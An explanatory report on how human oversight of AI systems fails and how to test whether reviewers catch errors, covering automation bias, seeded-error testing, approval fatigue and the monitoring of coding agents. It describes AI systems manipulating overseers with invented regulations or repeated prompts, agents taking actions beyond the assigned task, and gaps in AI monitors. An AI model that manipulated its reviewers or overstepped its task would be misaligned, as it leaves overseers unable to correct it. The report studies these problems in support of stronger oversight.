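# How human oversight of AI breaks down, and how to keep people able to correct AI systems

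## What correcting an AI system asks of people

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Lawmakers and companies rely on it where errors are serious and testing cannot rule them out, as in medical diagnosis, welfare administration, hiring and policing. They also increasingly use it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or making payments on their own. Assigning a person to watch a system does not by itself reduce harm, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight effective if harms become rarer or less severe.

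Oversight has to produce corrections. A correction is a change to an AI system, a limit on it or a stop, that follows from a human judgement and takes effect. When a safety filter trips automatically, that is not a correction, because no person judged anything. An audit report that a company files and ignores is not one either, because it changes nothing. Corrections range in size from rejecting one proposed payment to withdrawing a product from the market, and different people make them.

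### Four kinds of overseer

The most familiar kind of overseer reviews individual actions. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report before it enters the patient's file, or a programmer might reject a coding agent's request to delete a folder. A human check is a point where work pauses until a person makes a decision like these.

Raters work earlier in the process, comparing two answers from a chatbot and marking the better one. A training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the model towards the answers that people rate highly. Raters don't block any answers, and one careless rating harms no particular customer, but a consistent mistake among raters can change the answers that every customer gets.

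Auditors and regulators examine whole systems and the companies behind them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises and to explain them.

The public and its representatives decide which systems a society will accept at all. From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems intended to generate intimate images of people without their consent, a correction no individual reviewer could have made. Members of the public also act without waiting for legislation. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Motahhare Eslami uses the term "everyday oversight" to describe users investigating and publicising algorithmic harms that formal audits miss.

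European law uses "human oversight" more narrowly, to mean oversight by people who can intervene while a high-risk system is in use. The wider sense is more useful here because the same weaknesses occur in all four roles.

### The four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it (causal power), enough knowledge of what the system is doing and what an intervention would cause (epistemic access), command of their own attention and actions (self-control), and the wish to do the job for its proper purpose (fitting intentions). The argument is conceptual, based on what risk reduction requires and on theories of moral responsibility, and they did not test it on working overseers. They also treat effectiveness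 as a matter of degree, so how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting.

Suppose an AI system reads benefit claims and recommends payment, refusal or investigation, and a benefits officer must approve each letter before it goes out. The system recommends refusing a claim after counting the claimant's wages twice. If all four conditions hold, the officer opens the payslips, sees the duplicate, changes the decision and reports the fault.

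Without causal power, she still sees the duplicate, but the override button does nothing or her manager has told her not to press it. Something close to this happened in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

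Without epistemic access, she can override the system but can't tell when she should. Her screen shows a risk score and a one-line summary, but the payslips are in another database. She may also suspect an error but not know whether an override would help the claimant or freeze the claim for months.

A failure of self-control is harder to notice. On her ninetieth file of the day, she has the payslips open but misses the duplicate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

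Finally, she may see the error and let it through because her office rewards closing files. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume above accuracy. The EDPS concludes that staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that management's targets had distorted their intentions.

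In all these versions, the claimant gets the same refusal and the same approval appears in the file under the officer's name. A manager who reads the file cannot tell which condition failed, or that any did. The officer may also be blamed for something she could not prevent. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so on their account it is hard to justify blaming an officer who lacks one of them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

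The main threats to oversight differ in which condition they attack first:

| Threat | Condition it attacks first | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Self-control | After hours of approvals, the officer looks at evidence without taking it in |
| Misinformation | Epistemic access | The case summary gives the wrong income |
| Manipulation | Epistemic access | The explanation on screen cites a rule that does not exist |
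| Bribery | Fitting intentions | The software supplier hints at a job for her |
| Polarisation | Fitting intentions | She defends or resists the tool because of the party that introduced it |
| Dependence | Causal power | Nobody is left who can process claims by hand, so nobody dares to switch the system off |

One problem can threaten several of these conditions. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access and fitting intentions as well as self-control, and they say that some of these links still need empirical research. But even a rough diagnosis helps in choosing a remedy, since a course on cognitive bias won't help an officer whose manager forbids overrides.

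### Automation bias and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops can overstate how much the AI misled readers, since some would have misjudged an image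 without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a stricter measure from a review by Goddard and colleagues, counting only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match a wrong output.

Other studies find less automation bias, or none. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something like their real job, and these included all four that did not find it. Lack of incentive probably explains part of the effect. It does not easily explain the bias among the radiologists, who were experts reading mammograms, though in an experiment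 rather than a clinic.

Effort seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. Automation bias therefore varies, and an agency can't correct for it by a fixed amount. For the benefits officer, it depends on her screen, her workload and what happens to her when she disagrees with the system.

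How closely people check an AI system also depends on how good the system is. If it errs in two claims out of a hundred, an officer who approves everything is right ninety-eight times. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. If nothing bad follows for a while, the inattention reinforces itself, which Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

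*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, points out that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is harder still, because manual skill deteriorates without use and knowledge that people seldom need becomes difficult to retrieve. Yet the operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

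Bainbridge also worried that later generations of operators would never acquire the skills needed to monitor an automated plant. The first operators relied on what they had learned by running the plant by hand. A benefits office has the same problem once the last officers who decided claims unaided have retired.

Her argument applies only in part here. She held that if a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no operator can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. But a benefits officer can often recalculate an income in ten minutes, if someone gives her the time. The loop still applies reasonably well. Trust reduces checking, less checking erodes skill, and an officer who has lost skill has more reason than before to trust the system over herself. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research by Lee and Moray, which found that people who trust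 automation more than their own judgement are more likely to follow it.

Oversight can therefore decay with no new fault and no attacker. An engineer can repair a broken stop button and restore the officer's causal power, but lost skill leads to other losses. Once the officer rarely disagrees with the system, her manager may read the low override rate as proof that the system is accurate and double her caseload, which wears down her self-control. Once nobody can decide a claim by hand, switching the system off leaves claimants unpaid, so the officer loses causal power too. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

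### Persuasion and manipulation

Overseers should not distrust everything a system tells them, because an overseer who never changes her mind is also a bad check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public and found that, in both, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of automation bias was only 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it cannot settle whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common overall.

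Suppose the officer has blocked a refusal, and the system then shows her a payslip she had missed, from a second employer. She confirms that the income is real and lets the refusal stand. Her oversight has worked, because she changed her mind for a reason she could examine. If the system had instead cited an invented regulation, or repeated a prompt every few minutes until she gave in, that would have been manipulation, which means influencing someone by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving good reasons.

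A rough test is whether the influence would have worked just as well if the recommendation had been wrong. A genuine payslip supports a refusal only where the income exists. The nagging prompt pushes her to refuse whether or not refusing is right, so even if this refusal is correct, she is no longer acting as a check.

It is hard to judge when selecting facts counts as manipulation, because a display can contain only true facts and still mislead by leaving out those that favour the claimant. This seems to count as manipulation when the missing facts would have changed the reviewer's decision and the display gave her no hint that they existed. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but a benefits office doesn't need to settle this, because the omission does the same damage to the check whether a designer planned it or training happened to produce it. Counting how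 often reviewers change their minds doesn't measure manipulation, so the office also has to find out whether the changes were for the better.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, requires that providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be in a position to:

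- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, unless law on policing, migration, border control or asylum treats this requirement as disproportionate. Article 26 also requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

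Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overseers' causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but barely addresses whether their intentions fit the role. A target like Robodebt's would not obviously breach it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Critics such as Ben Green want evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so.

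The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that installs a high-risk Annex III tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore does not have to comply with Article 14 until August 2030.

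## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, which is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that an overseer stops. An organisation can therefore appoint trained reviewers and give them a stop button without knowing whether they stop anything. It is most likely to have their approval rate, which reveals very little about whether they catch errors.

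Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 requests in a month, of which 20 are dangerous. One reviewer rejects 300 requests at random and catches 0.6 of the 20 on average. A second reviewer reads carefully and also rejects 300, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so that rate doesn't show which reviewer catches more dangerous requests. The share of rejections that were correct would also understate the second reviewer's performance, because 282 of her 300 rejections were needless.

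An external audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). This figure doesn't show whether the officers were checking the recommendations. They could have checked every case and usually found the tool right, or they could have checked nothing.

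Asking reviewers doesn't establish whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect while all the automated checks still passed. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. When a defect made the checks fail visibly, participants readily identified the faulty output.

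### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones from how readily they object, which a single accuracy figure mixes together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The calculation starts from the catch rate and the false alarm rate, the share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

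The ability to tell good from bad is called sensitivity, written d′, and the readiness to object depends on the criterion, written c:

- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 3% becomes −1.88. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer does no better than chance. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily.

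| | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught, of 20 | 0.6 on average | 18 |
| Catch rate | 3% | 90% |
| Safe requests rejected, of 9,980 | 299.4 on average | 282 |
| False alarm rate | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The careful reviewer's catch rate can fall even if her sensitivity stays the same. If her manager complains about delays and she cuts her false alarms to 0.5%, she will reject only about 50 safe requests, but she will catch about 15 dangerous ones instead of 18. More training in spotting danger would not address the cause, because she still distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones as well as before but now needs more evidence before she objects.

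*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that how readily she should object depends on how common the errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a simple version, she should reject a request when its appearance is more than β times as likely in a dangerous request as in a safe one, where β is the number of safe requests per dangerous one, multiplied by the harm from a needless rejection and divided by the harm from a miss. Here there are 499 safe requests for each dangerous one. Her actual threshold is about 2.7, which is right if a miss is roughly 180 times as bad as a needless rejection. If a miss could empty a customer's account and a needless rejection wastes five minutes, she should object more often.

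False alarms can do serious harm too. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites research on American judges who overruled algorithmic risk assessments. If they had followed the recommendations, incarceration would have been considerably lower with no loss to public safety.

A test that ignores false alarms can make a bad check look excellent. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models approve or reject recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught over 99% of the errors. But as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had supposedly checked them, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The numbers do not carry over to people, because these overseers were AI models and always had the evidence of each error in front of them. But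 a test of human reviewers that counts only the errors they catch has the same scoring problem.

### Running a test

A test starts with a written statement of the error that the check exists to stop. The statement has to be specific enough for a tester to plant the error and count how often reviewers catch it, so "refusals that count the same wages twice" is more useful than "mistakes in benefit letters". If a check covers several kinds of error, each needs its own catch rate, since an officer may spot every duplicate payslip but miss every invented regulation. Some checks turn out to have no clear purpose. Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls, even one that it keeps mainly for audit. This is a vendor's opinion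 rather than evidence, but a tester needs the same explanation before starting.

The tester then places known errors, called seeded errors, among the real cases in the reviewer's normal queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad and replays of near misses. Near misses are probably the most realistic, because they nearly got through once. For old cases with no known right answer, the paper suggests that people first decide them with enough time and resources, and that the tester then compares those decisions with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

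Seeded errors should look like the other cases in the queue, and the software must hold them back if the reviewer approves them, so that no claimant receives a wrong refusal. The tester also needs cases known to be correct, to measure false alarms. What the reviewer does after spotting a problem also matters, because a benefits officer could flag double-counted wages and then enter another wrong figure. Walter describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias but did not improve their average decision.

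The number of seeded errors limits what the result can support. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% would catch 30 out of 30 only about 4% of the time, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.042. Catching all 30 therefore supports a true rate of about 90% or more at 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives these results:

| Seeded errors caught | True catch rate supported at 95% confidence |
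|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% or more |
| 27 of 30 | 76% or more |
| 30 of 30 | 90% or more |
| 45 of 46 | 90% or more |
| 59 of 59 | 95% or more |
| 299 of 299 | 99% or more |

The tester has to choose the number of seeded errors in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the confidence level meaningless. The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors are a fair sample of the real ones. But seeding usually makes errors more common than normal, and people miss rare targets more often, so the test probably overestimates the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

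Human intervention can also come too late. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after alerting its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. For each seeded error, the tester should record when the system proposed the action, when the reviewer saw it, when she rejected it and when the rejection took effect. If she rejects a letter at 10:04 but the print room sent it at 10:01, the check has failed even though she caught the error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of this problem when an agent keeps working while a person reviews, and recommends that every request for review state whether the single action, the whole task or all the agents will pause in the meantime. Switching off an entire system needs separate drills.

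Seeded errors test only for problems that somebody thought of, so the tester should also have someone re-examine a random sample of past approvals. That person should not know who approved them, and should have more time than the original reviewer had. This can reveal unexpected kinds of error, but it is a weak way to measure how often reviewers miss rare ones. The careful reviewer in the example approved 9,700 requests, two of them dangerous. A random sample of 300 would contain neither of the two 94% of the time. The reviewer who rejected at random approved about 19 dangerous requests, and a sample of 300 from his approvals would still contain none of them 54% of the time, so finding no errors in a sample barely helps to tell the two reviewers apart.

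Drawing more of the sample from high-risk cases helps. The EDPS recommends this, along with samples that represent the different groups of people affected, but points out that sampling finds errors only after they may have done harm. Including cases that no alarm flagged matters most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, an AI company, flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of those. Because the monitors flagged all 50, reading them cannot show people what the monitors missed.

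Finally, the tester has to repeat the whole process, because a result holds only for the staff, workload and AI system at the time of the test. An update to the system, a change of staff or a sharp rise in cases is a good reason to test again.

### What airports found

Airports have used seeded errors for more than twenty years. Threat image projection inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of real passengers' bags, usually in 1% to 4% of cases. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it wasn't fake, staff inspect the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests using the same technique for people who oversee automated decisions.

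Screeners who spot more of the inserted images also tend to find more real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Earlier results showed a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

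However, screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the inserted images. Someone who catches 90% of seeded errors may therefore catch fewer than 90% of real ones. Screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids, so the airport had no usable false alarm rate. Some of the high scorers may simply have been more willing to reject bags.

Comparing individual screeners took a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), so going from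 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many images. At this airport, reaching 0.9 required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, which was more than any screener saw.

The requirement doubled because catch rates rose until most screeners were near the maximum, and the scores no longer distinguished good screeners from very good ones. The data could not show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

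A bag either contains a gun or it doesn't, but an officer reviewing a benefits file may have to compare three documents, and two good officers may disagree about the answer. The airport studies are good evidence that seeded errors can measure how well a check works, but they don't show how many seeded errors a benefits office needs or how high its catch rate should be.

### Signs of decay between tests

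An office's existing records can show that human review may be getting worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, the age of the queue, and how often reviewers override the system or pass a case on. None of these measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, and each can change for innocent reasons, such as an officer getting faster with experience.

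Falling review times are more worrying if the cases are also getting harder. Suppose that over three months an officer's average time per file drops from six minutes to two, while the average file grows from eight pages to fourteen. To read everything, she would have to speed up from just over one page a minute to seven. An office can detect this only if it measures difficulty separately from the reviewer's behaviour, for example by the number of documents or the sum at stake.

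| Change | Innocent explanation | Reason to suspect decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override less often | The AI system has improved | Successful appeals have not fallen |
| Approvals speed up late in a shift | Easy cases arrive late | The same type of case also goes through faster |
| Fewer cases go to a supervisor | Reviewers have gained experience | New reviewers escalate less too |
| The queue disappears | The office has hired more staff | Staffing has not changed |

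When people find defects is a more direct sign of how well reviewers catch them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review but before the product went into use, or after it went into use. They would also record the defect's severity and how much AI helped with the review. If reviewers found 40 defects and others found 10 more afterwards, the reviewers caught at most 80%. The true rate may be much lower, because the log omits defects that nobody has found yet.

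Activity on the screen is easy to misread. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that even a long exchange with an AI system could be mindless if the replies were mainly ones like "yes" and "no". Someone who clicks nothing for five minutes may be reading carefully. If on-screen activity suggests careless reviewing, it makes sense to run the next seeded test early, before anyone draws conclusions about the reviewers.

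### Gaming, surveillance and unrealistic tests

Reviewers who know they will be judged by a test may learn to pass it without getting better at their work. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and screeners say they sometimes recognise an inserted image because it looks artificial. Instant feedback can also mislead, because a screener who is told that a suspicious bag contained no inserted image may wrongly assume that it contains no threat. A benefits office can reduce gaming by changing its seeded errors often, scoring false alarms as well as catches, and having outsiders run occasional unannounced tests of the whole process, but it can't remove the incentive while pay or promotion depends on the score.

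Staff may also reasonably object that this is surveillance. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their volunteers' gaze and heart activity, and an employer could be tempted to do the same. But an office can measure a catch rate without such recordings, and usually it should not score individuals either. If ten officers share 30 seeded errors, each sees three, far too few to judge any of them. The office can tell staff that it runs tests, as the airport did, and publish results only for the team. If the results are poor, it should look first at workload, screens and instructions. The EDPS makes a similar point about accidents, where blaming the operator hides how the organisation made the error likely.

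Seeded errors may not resemble real ones, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Airports have measured part of this problem. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 inserted images. About one image in six looked artificial because the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that removing those images would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* had already recommended a large library of images that represent the items screeners need to find.

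That reply works less well for AI systems, which can fail in ways nobody has seen. Adding near misses and surprises from the random sample can keep a library of past errors more current, but a good score is still evidence only of how well reviewers catch the kinds of error in the test.

### Proposals to require tests by law

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter argued that tests of human oversight should be part of the conformity assessment, the procedure providers use to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened had nobody intervened. The Parliament Magazine piece, from the same period, called for mandatory randomised controlled trials. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but does not require these tests or trials.

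Regulators could instead rely on checklists, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether reviewers have been trained on automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can satisfy a checklist without effective oversight. Oversight by the Polish job advisers might well have passed one, even though their managers discouraged overrides. But experiments take money and expertise that small companies may lack, and results from one workplace may not apply in another. For some duties, such as preventing unfairness, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result.

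A checklist seems reasonable for low-stakes uses of AI, but it is a poor substitute for testing reviewers on 30 deliberately planted errors when a missed error could deprive someone of income or liberty. A benefits agency could run such a test without a research department. It would still have to report who designed the errors and how often reviewers rejected correct outputs, because otherwise it could pass by choosing easy errors or having reviewers reject everything.

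The companies that build the most advanced AI increasingly use AI agents to review other agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a task force at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a United States body, set a minimum standard for what these companies disclose about this practice. They suggest starting with measures that focus on how far companies have handed review and decision-making over to AI agents. The standard would require disclosure but would not set a level that companies must meet.

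Walter proposes that the law limit or prohibit human oversight where tests show that it does not prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine piece recommends against using a system in its current form if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent. Walter's proposal would remove a false assurance of safety, but on its own it would leave the same system running with nobody checking it. If the safety case for a high-risk system depends on the reviewer, a failed test is a reason to restrict the system until the review works or another safeguard replaces it.

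## Keeping reviewers attentive under many approval requests

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 dangerous requests in a morning test may catch far fewer by late afternoon. This is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. Attention can fail in at least four ways, and rest helps with only some of them, although the name suggests plain tiredness.

### Four ways attention fails

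People become less attentive during a long watch. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied radar operators, asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare signals is hard and stressful, whereas many psychologists attribute the decline to boredom. If Warm and his colleagues are right, a reviewer with a quiet queue needs rest as well as more variety.

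People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even when they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published experiments with a search task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The dangerous requests in the earlier example, 20 among 10,000, are five times rarer still. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other items about as well as before but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets again, so seeded errors may help reviewers as well as test them.

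Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts from their software as they received more of them, especially repeats. Users of AI agents often stop reading approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 user reports to automatic approval through settings like "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking. Some people chose automatic approval because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The reports also describe prompts that showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

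Finally, a reviewer can have too much to read. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, were wrong. In a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items and the participant believed the log, although the cart held two. The researchers then built a clearer display and tested it with 12 people. These participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

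In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes the strain of checking too much from the inattention that comes with having too little to do, and points out that one person can suffer both on the same day. These problems can need opposite remedies. Shortening the queue helps an overloaded reviewer but may make a bored one even less attentive.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

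Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an AI classifier that sorts actions into safe and dangerous replaces most of the approval prompts. Anthropic explained its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which includes an experiment on how well people answer such prompts.

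A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

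Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

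Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue or habit seems a likely cause of the drop, but people who click through prompts quickly are also more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could explain part of it. Most of the failure was there from the beginning, when testers already missed about five dangerous commands in six.

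The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to human reviewers in general. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to support a change that it also says makes users more productive. The testers had no project of their own to lose and faced only one kind of decision. Anthropic also reports no false alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier. Its comparison of real sessions had a similar result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

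People did much better in an experiment without a corporate sponsor. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The sessions were short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed. The two studies' percentages therefore measure different things, but together they suggest that prompt design matters a great deal.

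Claude Code's usage figures suggest the same. Users reject 3% of requests to take an action but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most individual commands are safe, which must explain part of the gap, and users may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Still, plans come up less often and concern questions users probably have opinions about.

### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

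Programmers already have far more AI-written work to review than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting, had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

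On these figures, the number of changes with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, so the reviewers had not become lazy. But the number of changes without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

It is less clear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Much of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the defects may not have surfaced yet, since He and colleagues could not measure incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic.

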